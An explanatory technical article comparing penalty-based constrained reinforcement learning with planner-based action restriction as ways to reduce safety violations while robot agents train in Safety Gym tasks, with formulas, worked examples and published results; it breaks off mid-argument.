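# Can planning safety into an agent's action space reduce violations during training? A comparison with penalty-based constrained learning

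## What is a safety violation during training, and how is it counted?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent should follow, such as that a robot should not hit a person or a car should not leave the road. An untrained agent has no information about which actions break those rules, so it usually breaks them many times while it learns. Penalty-based constrained learning leaves every action available and subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward for violations, until they become rare. A different approach restricts the actions themselves, using a planner or filter that lets through only behaviour it classifies as safe. Whether this restriction reduces violations during training depends partly on what counts as a violation, which researchers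 define in different ways even when they use the same terms.

In a common test problem, a small robot has to push a box to a marked goal on a floor with circular danger zones called hazards. The *state* is the positions of the robot, box, goal and hazards at one moment, along with the robot's speed. An *action* is one setting of the motors, such as a little forward thrust and a slight left turn. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which in this task is higher when the robot has moved closer to the box or the box closer to the goal. An *episode* is one run of the task, here 1,000 steps long, after which the simulator shuffles the layout and the robot starts again.

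*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. At the start, the motor commands are close to random. Later, the learning algorithm still adds some random variation to the policy's choices, because otherwise the agent might never discover a better route. Some of these trials take the robot through a hazard. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test problems that includes the box-pushing task, gives the example of a factory robot arm that at first flails and could hit nearby workers.

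### Cost budgets and hard constraints

Most work in the field states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Besides the reward, the environment issues a second number at every step, the cost. In the box-pushing task the cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard at that step and 0 if it is not. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, T for the last step of an episode, and π for the policy. The problem is then to

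maximise J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, and d is a budget that a human designer picks. Some authors give later steps less weight in both sums, which changes nothing essential.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind Safety Gym, gives two reasons for keeping cost separate from reward. First, a designer who writes a fixed penalty into the reward cannot know beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not address safety during training. In a CMDP, the designer instead sets the acceptable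 total cost, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on cost until the average total meets that limit.

However, that budget applies to an average over episodes. If d is 25 and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, a policy that clips the edge of a hazard for 25 steps in every episode meets the budget. So does a policy that avoids hazards in 39 out of 40 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth inside one, since 1,000 steps over 40 episodes also averages 25 per episode.

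Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to CMDPs on this ground: they can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs. Their alternative is a hard constraint. If F is the set of failure states and s_t the state at step t, they require

Pr[s_t is outside F at every step t] = 1.

Neither of the two policies above satisfies this. Intermediate formulations also exist, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven in common use. One caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. The two policies have the same average cost, but the edge-clipper enters an unsafe state in 100% of episodes and the other policy does so in 2.5%.

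A constraint on average cost becomes a hard constraint when the budget is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so if their average is exactly 0, every run has zero cost, except with probability zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact in *SB-TRPO* to write a hard constraint in CMDP form. They accept that a positive budget makes sense for costs such as wear or battery drain, where a moderate total is tolerable, but they see no meaningful acceptable amount for collisions with people.

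### Safety at convergence and safe exploration

Each of these formulas describes a single policy, but training produces a long series of slightly different policies, and the robot acts on every one. The final policy can satisfy the strictest hard constraint even if the robot collided thousands of times during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a way to keep exploration within the constraints or to evaluate how well an algorithm did so.

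The phrase "safe reinforcement learning" covers two aims. The first is what Gronauer (2022) calls "safety at convergence" in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks. The agent has to satisfy the constraints only at the end of training, and its exploration may be unsafe. The second aim is safe exploration, where violations count at every training step.

Several authors state that they pursue only safety at convergence. Gronauer disregards violations during training as long as the learned policy complies in the end. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) seeks a finished policy that is safe at each step, and distinguishes this from allowing no violations during training. Wagner and colleagues place safe exploration outside their scope, even though their constraint is a hard one. The phrase "hard constraint"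 or "zero cost" in a title therefore indicates how strict the rule is, but not whether it applies during training.

Finishing training within a cost limit is weak evidence that an algorithm avoided violations along the way. Gronauer tested one unconstrained algorithm and four constrained ones, tuning each separately for each task. TRPO-L, a penalty-based algorithm, finished within its cost limit in 13 of the 16 tasks, but none of the five algorithms avoided violations throughout training. Gronauer concluded that algorithms of this type may be unsuitable where constraints must hold at all times, as in safe exploration with real robots.

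Ignoring training violations is reasonable in a simulator, where a robot that drives through a hazard harms nothing and only the finished policy moves to the physical machine. Gronauer even considers such failures desirable, since the agent learns from bad outcomes. Violations matter more when the agent learns on hardware, because a failure can break the robot or damage its surroundings. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications for which researchers have tried to enforce safety at each step of learning. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that more training would move into the real world, because simulators would not reproduce complex systems, or people's interactions with machines, accurately enough.

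Many projects fall in between. A team may train a policy in simulation and then fine-tune it on the physical robot. Violations in the simulator are harmless, but the policy explores again during fine-tuning, and each violation on the robot has real consequences. Physical precautions can help. OpenAI's announcement mentions a barrier around the factory arm, or a switch that stops it when someone comes too close, but adds that such simple measures will not always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions.

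### Four ways to count

*Cost per episode* is the sum of the costs in one episode. Researchers usually average it over a batch of episodes and plot it against training time. *Cumulative violations* are the sum of all costs during training. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, dividing that sum by the number of training steps gives the *percentage of training steps in violation*. Ray and colleagues call this the cost rate, and Zhang and colleagues call it the total cost rate. *Final evaluation cost* is the average cost per episode of the finished policy in separate test runs.

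Those test runs often differ from training in how the policy chooses actions, as well as in timing. Gronauer switches off the random variation in the policy's actions before testing. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a planner-based method for the box-pushing task, does the same and tests each policy over 50 episodes. The final figure can therefore be lower than the last point on the training curve, even though the agent has learned nothing in between.

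An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two methods each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. During the first half of training, the robot spends 100 steps per episode in hazards with method A and 1 step per episode with method B. During the second half, it spends none with either method.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode, first half of training | 100 | 1 |
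| Cost per episode, second half of training | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative violations | 50,000 | 500 |
| Training steps in violation | 5% | 0.05% |
| Final evaluation cost | 0 | 0 |

The methods tie on final evaluation cost, but their cumulative violations differ by a factor of one hundred. Smaller differences of this kind occur in real experiments. In one task Zhang and colleagues used, a cart has to balance a pole without letting it swing too fast. Two penalty-based methods had nearly equal violation rates in final testing, at 0.03% and 0.02% of steps. During training, the rates were 9.05% and 2.07%, or roughly 9,000 and 2,000 unsafe steps out of 100,000.

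Ray and colleagues argued for reporting cost over all of training, alongside the reward and cost of the final policy. Before 2019, some researchers had compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others had counted entries into unsafe states. Ray and colleagues preferred counting, and wanted to include everything the agent did in training, not just separate test episodes. They chose the cost rate mainly because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They also preferred to count all costs, not only those above the budget, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. Unlike a total, a rate also allows comparison between training runs of different lengths, and it is easy to relate to the budget. With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run whose average episode complied has a cost rate of at most 25/1,000, or 0.025.

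They conceded that the measure has weaknesses. A long run can hide a bad start. If method A in the table trained for another 9,000 clean episodes, its rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, but its total would still be 50,000 violations. A run whose cost varies widely can also have the same rate as a steady one. For a physical robot, the cumulative count is probably more informative, since further training does not undo the damage. Neither number measures severity. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, grazing the rim of a hazard counts the same as crossing its centre.

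### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on training violations comes from Safety Gym and its successor. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which moves and turns on a plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a series of target positions. In the Push task, it has to move a box to them, which is harder because it must control its contact with the box while avoiding obstacles. In the Button task, it has to press the correct one of several buttons. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, incurring a cost at every step inside. Other tasks add fragile vases, rigid pillars or moving objects. Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. The simulator rearranges the layout for each episode, so an agent cannot succeed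 by memorising one safe path.

The cost does not count every collision. The level 1 Push task contains a pillar, but according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the cost calculation excludes it, so a robot could hit the pillar repeatedly and still have a recorded cost of zero.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software connecting it to its physics engine stopped receiving updates. They kept the three robots and the Goal and Push tasks, and added two robots and new tasks, including some with speed limits, some for several agents and some in which the agent sees only camera images. They also published a library of 16 algorithms. Their results tables give each algorithm's reward and its cost as a multiple of the limit, but not the cost accumulated over training. A separate chart shows how episode costs spread around the limit during training.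 *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy. This comparison leaves out the third number that Ray and colleagues recommended.

The customary limit in both suites is a cost of 25 per episode. Safety Gym has no built-in threshold; Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments, and later authors kept it. In the tables of Ji and colleagues, a penalty-based algorithm on the easier Goal task with the Point robot has a relative cost of 0.91, which counts as compliance even though it means about 23 unsafe steps in an average episode. The same limit can also allow very different levels of risk, depending on episode length. Gronauer applies a limit of 25 to some tasks with episodes of only 250 steps, so a compliant policy may spend a tenth of its time in violation. Wagner and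 colleagues criticise positive limits for confusing the problem statement with an algorithm setting, and Yang and colleagues evaluate against a limit of 0.

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is especially loose as a standard for training. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for ten million steps each. A run that reached this limit in every episode would accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps.

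## Why do penalty-based methods violate constraints while they learn?

Penalty-based methods usually base the penalty weight on costs the agent has already incurred, so some violations during training result directly from the method. Others occur because the weight responds late and then overshoots, because the algorithm has only noisy estimates of cost, or because the cost budget is above zero, which permits violations even when everything else works.

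### The Lagrangian update

With a fixed penalty weight λ, the agent maximises J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training instead. It uses the function

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and searches for a policy that makes L large and a weight λ ≥ 0 that makes L small. When cost is above the budget d, a larger λ makes L smaller. When cost is below the budget, a smaller λ does. In practice, the algorithm repeats four steps:

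1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate J_c.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, acts as an exchange rate between cost and reward. At λ = 2, an extra unit of cost is worthwhile only if it brings more than two units of reward.

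Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can perform the policy update. The two most common choices are trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which give TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO caps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. PPO achieves a similar effect with less computation by clipping the ratio between the new and old probability of each action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Both caps make learning more stable by limiting how much behaviour changes in each update, but they don't limit constraint violations. A policy that often drives through hazards will still do so after the next update, because the update cannot change it much.

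### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes in each episode. A shortcut earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 4, while a detour earns 6 and has no cost. λ starts at 0, and the algorithm updates it after every episode with a step size η of 0.05. If the routes tie, the robot takes the detour. After the penalty, the shortcut is worth 10 − 4λ, so the robot prefers it as long as λ is below 1.

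With a budget of 0, each shortcut raises λ by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. After five shortcuts, λ reaches 1, and the robot takes the detour from then on. With a budget of 1, each shortcut raises λ by only 0.05 × (4 − 1) = 0.15, and each detour lowers it by 0.05.

| Episode | Budget 0: λ and choice | Budget 1: λ and choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, shortcut | 0.00, shortcut |
| 5 | 0.80, shortcut | 0.60, shortcut |
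| 6 | 1.00, detour | 0.75, shortcut |
| 7 | 1.00, detour | 0.90, shortcut |
| 8 | 1.00, detour | 1.05, detour |
| 9 | 1.00, detour | 1.00, detour |
| 10 | 1.00, detour | 0.95, shortcut |
| 11 | 1.00, detour | 1.10, detour |
| 12 | 1.00, detour | 1.05, detour |
| 13 | 1.00, detour | 1.00, detour |
| 14 | 1.00, detour | 0.95, shortcut |

With a budget of 1, the robot settles into taking one shortcut every four episodes. Its average cost is 1, exactly the budget, and its average reward is (10 + 3 × 6)/4 = 7. No policy that meets this budget on average can earn more than 7, so the algorithm is working correctly even though the violations never stop.

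A larger step size shortens the initial run of shortcuts. With η = 0.25, the robot switches after a single shortcut when the budget is 0, but with a budget of 1 it still ends up taking one shortcut in four.

### The agent has to incur costs first

In the example with a budget of 0, a fixed weight of 1 would have prevented every violation, but to choose it, the designer would have had to know that the shortcut's 4 extra units of reward come with 4 units of cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives a general condition for its own fixed-weight method, which is that the weight must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. In a realistic task, nobody knows this multiplier before training, and too large a weight can keep the agent from learning the task.

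The example also makes the problem easier by letting the robot know the cost of both routes from the start, yet it still takes the shortcut. A real agent begins without this knowledge. In Safety Gymnasium, the robot's observations include lidar signals from nearby hazards, but it can't tell that hazards are costly until it drives into one and receives a cost. The algorithm uses such experiences to train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost. If the agent never violated a constraint, the critic's training data would contain only zero costs, and it could not learn which situations lead to danger.

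A better rule for updating λ can make the agent respond faster to violations, but it cannot remove this cause, because some violations must occur before the agent can respond to them. The exception is an agent that starts with relevant knowledge, such as a policy that is already safe or a critic trained on earlier data.

### The multiplier lags and overshoots

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain the lag by adding up all the updates. Ignoring the floor at zero, the multiplier after t updates is

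λ_t = λ_0 + η[(J_c(π_0) − d) + … + (J_c(π_{t−1}) − d)].

So λ depends on the whole history of costs above and below the budget, and the latest cost contributes only one term. Control engineers call this integral control.

To see why it overshoots, suppose cost starts far above the budget. The multiplier λ rises as long as cost exceeds the budget, so it is at its highest when cost first comes down to the limit. Cost therefore keeps falling, and the agent becomes overcautious. λ then falls until cost has climbed back to the budget. By then the penalty is at its weakest, so cost rises past the limit and violations begin again. The robot in the example avoids wide swings because it changes routes instantly, whereas a neural network changes its behaviour gradually.

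Some of the lag is deliberate, because the theory behind these methods assumes that the policy has nearly adapted to the current multiplier λ before λ changes again. The algorithm in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) updates its multipliers only once every 200 policy steps, at a tenth of the policy's learning rate.

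With a budget of zero, λ can never decrease, because cost cannot fall below zero. This prevents the cycle in which the penalty falls and violations return, but it also means that each accidental violation, including those from random exploration, raises the penalty permanently. This may be one reason strict budgets so often lead to overly cautious policies.

### Cost estimates are wrong

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost constraint directly at each update, so it doesn't need a multiplier to build up first. CPO maximizes reward over policies whose predicted cost is within the budget d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. If no policy within that distance meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward.

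*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it by a wide margin, although in principle an agent that starts within its budget should stay there. It attributes this to noisy estimates of how an update will change cost, and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is already close to the limit. The policy can therefore move straight toward the limit, where a small error is enough to push it over.

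There is also an error that more data would not remove. CPO predicts the new policy's cost from episodes that the old policy generated, but the new policy will visit somewhat different states. In the worst case, the prediction is too low by

√(2δ) × γε_c / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, and ε_c is the largest average change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 14 times ε_c. It is a pessimistic bound, and typical errors are probably much smaller. But it means that an update can satisfy CPO's condition on paper and still exceed the budget when the robot carries it out.

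Milosevic and colleagues also tested the effect of estimation error by adding random noise to the cost estimates while training a four-legged robot with their successor to CPO. The more noise they added, the more excess cost accumulated during training.

### The budget permits violations

The shortcut example with a budget of 1 has no estimation error, and the robot still violates the constraint for ever. The update rule shows why. Because of the floor at zero, λ increases by at least η(J_c − d) at every step. Adding up K steps and rearranging gives

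(J_c(π_0) − d) + … + (J_c(π_{K−1}) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/η.

If λ stays bounded, the total on the left does too, so the average excess over the budget cannot stay above zero as training continues. This guarantee allows safe episodes to cancel unsafe ones. In the first 1,000 episodes, the robot takes 255 shortcuts, each 3 units over the budget, for a total excess of 765. It also takes 745 detours, each 1 unit under. The net excess is 20, and it never goes above 22 however long training lasts, even though the robot takes about 250 more shortcuts in every further 1,000 episodes.

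Milosevic and colleagues avoid this cancellation by counting only the cost above the limit. Their measure, cost regret, is the sum of max(0, J_c(π_k) − d) over all policies in a training run. They mention that Efroni and colleagues (2020) and Müller and colleagues (2024) used a similar measure in related theoretical work. In the example, the cost regret after 1,000 episodes is 765.

Even so, cost regret does not count every violation. A robot that picks the shortcut at random with probability 1/4 in each episode violates the constraint about as often as before, but its policy has an expected cost of exactly 1, so its cost regret is zero.

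Setting the budget to zero removes this permission, but existing algorithms often perform poorly with a zero budget. Wagner and colleagues construct a small problem in which the best route passes through a state with one safe and one unsafe action. An agent that learns to pick the safe action there can take this route without incurring any cost. But while the policy still sometimes picks the unsafe action, entering the state raises expected cost, so CPO never becomes more likely to enter it. CPO learns to avoid the state and earns less reward than a perfectly safe policy could.

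### Improvements to the multiplier

Several research groups have tried to reduce violations during training while keeping penalties. Milosevic and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they recorded cost regret for ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They ran each algorithm on each task for ten million steps, with five random seeds. The table shows six of the algorithms on three tasks. In AntVelocity, a four-legged robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit. PointGoal is the Goal task with the Point robot, and CarButton is the Button task with the Car robot.

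| Cost regret over training | AntVelocity | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,768 | 5,136 | 22,554 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2,774 | 4,095 | 10,343 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,417 | 2,234 | 3,256 |
| CPO | 1,324 | 2,532 | 6,067 |
| C-TRPO | 244 | 2,460 | 6,300 |
| P3O | 11 | 1,215 | 12,134 |

The PID multiplier is the oldest of the remedies for lag. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed it in 2020, borrowing a standard design from control engineering. To the accumulated excess, the multiplier adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to whether the excess is growing or shrinking. The penalty can therefore rise as soon as cost does and fall before cost has dropped too far.

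The PID version had lower cost regret than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks. On PointGoal, it reduced cost regret by 57%, though average reward also fell, from 9.4 to 6.1. However, in their work on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues as evidence that PID often fails to beat the plain update.

PID control prevents no violations in the shortcut example. With a budget of 0 and a proportional term of 0.1 times the latest excess, the robot switches to the detour after three shortcuts instead of five. The proportional term then drops to zero, λ falls back to 0.6, and the robot returns to the shortcut. It stays on the detour only once the accumulated term alone reaches 1, which takes five shortcuts in total, as many as without the proportional term. The example has no gradual overshoot for PID to correct, so all its violations occur because the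 robot must incur costs before λ is high enough to deter it.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, which uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), goes further in the same direction. It estimates from recent costs how much noise and policy changes are pushing cost up or down, and adjusts λ to compensate. It also replaces the fixed budget d with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and shrinks smoothly to d. The method deliberately tolerates violations early in training because trying to close the whole gap at once makes λ jump, which leads to more violations later. Removing the moving target from one version raised its violation rate from 33% to 65%.

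The advertised reduction of up to 74% in violations with ADRC matches a comparison on RacecarGoal, in which a car-like robot has to reach targets. The violation rate during training was 79% with PID and 20% with ADRC at one parameter setting, but another value of the same parameter gave 70%. In the main results for this task, PPO's rate was 81% with the plain multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC, about a third lower than with PID. With two other learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, ADRC improved on PID by less than four percentage points. These rates presumably describe how often episode cost exceeded the budget. If 81% of all steps had been unsafe, the average cost per episode would have been in the hundreds, but it was 54.

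ADRC clearly reduces lag and the effects of noise, but the agent must still experience costs. In nearly all of these experiments, it still exceeded its budget for more than a quarter of training.

Augmented Lagrangian methods address the delay more directly. In addition to λ times the excess, they subtract a second penalty, ρ/2 times the square of the excess, which takes effect before λ rises. In the shortcut example with a budget of 0, the excess is 4, so the second penalty is 8ρ. At ρ = 0.5, this lowers the value of the shortcut from 10 to 6, and the robot takes the detour from the first episode.

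That result depends on the robot having the shortcut's cost in advance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a learned cost critic, which can predict unsafe states only after training on some. Their algorithm also trains a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. After training, the multipliers around obstacles were higher when the robot moved faster, in line with its longer braking distance. Their learning curves show fewer violations and smaller swings than those of a multiplier network with the usual update. They do not report total violations during training, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit is. The quadratic term can remove the delay between detecting a cost and penalising it, but not the delay before the agent discovers the cost.

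### Penalties that start before the limit

Other researchers kept the budget but made the algorithm react before cost reaches it. C-TRPO, the method of Milosevic and colleagues, changes how CPO measures the distance between policies. It adds to the KL divergence a term that grows without limit as the new policy's cost approaches the budget. Each update can move the policy at most a fixed distance, so if the agent started with a safe policy and the algorithm could calculate this distance exactly, no policy during training would exceed the budget.

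Neither condition usually holds. The distance depends on the cost of a policy that has not yet run, so C-TRPO has to estimate it, and errors can push the agent over the limit. The algorithm then switches to reducing cost alone, as CPO does. In the experiments, it resumed normal training only once cost had fallen to 80% of the budget. An agent with an unsafe initial policy has to start in this recovery phase.

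C-TRPO had lower cost regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks. On AntVelocity, its regret was 82% lower, with almost the same reward. On PointGoal the difference was only 3%, well within the variation between runs, and on CarButton C-TRPO did slightly worse. Its advantage was large on three of the four speed-limit tasks but mostly small on the tasks that involve navigating among hazards, which are closer to a robot avoiding people or obstacles. Even the ideal version of C-TRPO would limit only each policy's average cost.

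*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier penalty to the objective. The penalty grows as cost approaches the budget from below and continues as a straight line above it, so it never becomes infinite. On the HalfCheetah speed-limit task, with a budget of 450, the method's average episode cost was 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for TRPO-Lagrangian. On the Walker task both methods met the budget, and TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower average cost. The clearest improvement is therefore in consistency between runs. The paper also states a theorem that its method accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows with training time. But it sets each budget at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, so a compliant robot still incurs hundreds of units of cost per episode.

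IP3O, the method of Hazra and colleagues, gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the budget, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. If x is the estimated excess, the algorithm subtracts a fixed weight times

- x, when x is zero or more;
- α(exp(x/α) − 1), when x is negative.

The second expression is negative, so subtracting it adds to the agent's score. It levels off at −α, so the agent can't keep increasing this bonus by avoiding danger without doing anything useful. A larger α favours safety. Hazra and colleagues report the lowest total violations among the methods they compared on speed-limit tasks and on Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym. In Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, they set α to only 0.1 to obtain more reward, and they acknowledge that the policy frequently violated the constraint.

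Starting the penalty early probably reduces overshoot, because the policy slows down before it reaches the boundary, and it also leaves a margin for estimation errors. However, a wide margin can reduce reward. P3O, which penalises excess cost with a weight that the designer controls, had about half of C-TRPO's cost regret on PointGoal, but its average reward was 5.7, compared with 20.9 for C-TRPO. On CarButton, the PID version had the lowest cost regret in the table but a negative average reward. A robot can avoid many violations by failing to do its task, so cost during training is not very informative without the reward.

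### What penalties do not require

Penalty-based methods remain popular despite these problems because they need very little information. The Lagrangian update uses only the total cost of completed episodes, so it does not need a map of the hazards or a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Hazra and colleagues assume that the agent does not know how its actions change the environment, and their robots detect hazards through sensors as they move.

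Methods that check or replace actions usually need more than a penalty does. Wagner and colleagues note that shielding, in which a separate component intervenes when the policy proposes an unsafe action, typically requires an accurate dynamics model and can require a lot of computation. Milosevic and colleagues note that methods that learn a model can offer stability and safety guarantees, but that learning the model is not always feasible. A penalty requires only that someone can recognise a violation after it happens. The same update rule therefore works for a wheeled robot among hazards and a four-legged robot with a speed limit, even if nobody can predict which motor commands will cause a violation.

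## How can a planner build safety into the actions an agent chooses from?

A penalty deters an agent from hazards only after the agent has driven through some of them. If the designers already know that the hazards are dangerous, and the robot can sense where they are, a planner can compute a path around them before the robot moves, so the agent does not need this experience. Yang and colleagues build such a planner into the learning problem, which they call a safety-embedded Markov decision process (SEMDP). The agent chooses subgoals rather than motor commands. A *subgoal* is a point on the floor for the robot to head towards, and the planner computes a path in that direction that stays clear of the hazards.

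### Policy, trajectory optimizer and follower

The policy is a neural network that receives the same observations as before, but it now outputs the subgoal's position relative to the robot, up to 2 m away along each axis. The policy is the only part of the system that learns the box-pushing task.

The trajectory optimizer turns the subgoal into a path of 30 waypoints. It keeps the path away from hazards and from the pillar, which can trap the robot even though touching it isn't a safety violation. The optimizer doesn't treat the box as an obstacle, because the robot has to push it. The path can therefore run straight through the box, and the optimizer doesn't need to model how the box slides or turns when pushed. The policy learns by trial and error which subgoals move the box towards its goal.

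The follower is a second neural network, which chooses the motor commands that take the robot along the path. Yang and colleagues train it beforehand, for one million steps, in a simulation that contains only the robot and a target 0.2 to 0.4 m away. The simulation has no hazards, so this stage involves no violations. The follower's reward at each step is how much closer the robot has moved to the target. Later, when the follower tracks a path, its target is the next waypoint at least 0.2 m from the robot. One of the test robots, Mass, can move directly in any direction and does not need a trained follower.

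During training, the three components work together in a loop:

1. The policy observes the current state and picks a subgoal, with some randomness.
2. The trajectory optimizer plans a path from the robot's position towards the subgoal.
3. For k steps, the follower chooses motor commands, the robot executes them, and the algorithm adds up the rewards.
4. The algorithm stores the state before the k steps, the subgoal, the state after the k steps and the total reward.
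5. The algorithm updates the policy using stored data, and the loop starts again with a new subgoal, even if the robot has not reached the old one.

Yang and colleagues' method replans every ten steps, so the agent makes about 100 decisions in a 1,000-step episode. From the agent's point of view, the optimizer and the follower are part of the environment. If the optimizer bends the path around a hazard, the agent records only the state, the subgoal it chose, the reward and the next state. The stored data contain no waypoints, motor commands or costs.

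The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method with no mechanism for constraints. SAC learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for varying its choices, which helps it explore. When the actions are motor commands, exploring includes driving into hazards. In the SEMDP, the agent explores by trying different destinations, and the optimizer still determines the route.

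### The optimizer's objective and constraints

Write x_1, …, x_30 for the waypoints, v_1, …, v_30 for the planned velocities at those points, p for the robot's current position and g for the subgoal. The trajectory optimizer chooses the waypoints and velocities that minimise

‖x_30 − g‖²,

the squared distance between the end of the path and the subgoal, subject to three constraints:

- **Start position:** ‖x_1 − p‖² must be at most a small constant, so that the path begins where the robot is.
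- **Smoothness:** a weighted sum of the squared sizes of x_{i+1} − x_i − v_iΔt and v_{i+1} − v_i, over all neighbouring waypoints, must be at most another constant. Here Δt is the time between waypoints.
- **Obstacle distance:** the sum of h(d) over all pairs of a waypoint and an obstacle must be at most 0, where d is the distance between the two.

The smoothness sum is zero for a straight path at constant speed and grows with sharp turns or sudden changes in speed. It takes the place of a model of the robot's dynamics. Yang and colleagues assume the robot can follow any path that is smooth enough, and the follower ignores the planned velocities.

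The obstacle term is

h(d) = (ε′ − d)² if d is at most ε′, and 0 otherwise.

The margin ε′ is 0.5 m in training. It is at least as large as the distance at which the environment starts to assign a cost, to allow for errors in sensing and steering. As with a zero budget on average cost, every term has to be 0 because none can be negative.

The constraint applies only at the waypoints, so the robot could come closer to an obstacle between them. The difference in distance is small if the waypoints are close together. For example, if two neighbouring waypoints are 0.2 m apart and each is 0.5 m from an obstacle's centre, the straight line between them comes within about 0.49 m of the centre, only about one centimetre closer than the waypoints.

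The subgoal appears in the objective but not in the constraints, so the path does not have to reach it. If the agent picks a subgoal inside a hazard, the optimizer can return a safe path that ends nearby. The agent can therefore choose a bad subgoal without violating a constraint, and still observe the result.

Planning the whole path also matters when the subgoal is safe. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method without a planner that uses a learned cost model to penalise the high-level policy for choosing unsafe subgoals. With this penalty alone, the high-level policy could learn to choose safe points that the low-level policy could not reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. The low-level policy then had to find a long way around by itself.

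### Raising λ before the robot moves

Yang and colleagues again use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to solve the constrained problem. For a given λ, a standard numerical method called Levenberg–Marquardt searches for the path that minimises the squared distance to the subgoal plus λ times the constraint terms. If the path violates the obstacle constraint, the optimiser raises λ and searches again until it finds one that doesn't. If the robot is already within the margin of an obstacle, the program sets λ to its maximum so that the robot leaves as quickly as possible.

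The full mathematical formulation gives each constraint its own multiplier, but the implementation uses a single λ for all three. Raising λ therefore makes the subgoal less important relative to the constraints, without changing how the constraints are weighted against one another.

The procedure resembles the Lagrangian update in penalty-based learning, but its failed attempts use only computing time. When the trajectory optimizer raises λ, it discards a path that the robot has never driven. In the penalty-based shortcut example with a budget of 0, each increase of λ followed a violation.

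### Why every subgoal should be safe to try

The argument that this design prevents violations during exploration has three premises:

1. The planner has correct information about which objects are dangerous and where they are.
2. A safe path exists from the robot's current state, and the optimizer returns one.
3. The follower keeps the robot on that path.

The rest follows in four steps:

4. Whatever subgoal the agent picks, the planned path avoids all hazards. This relies on premises 1 and 2.
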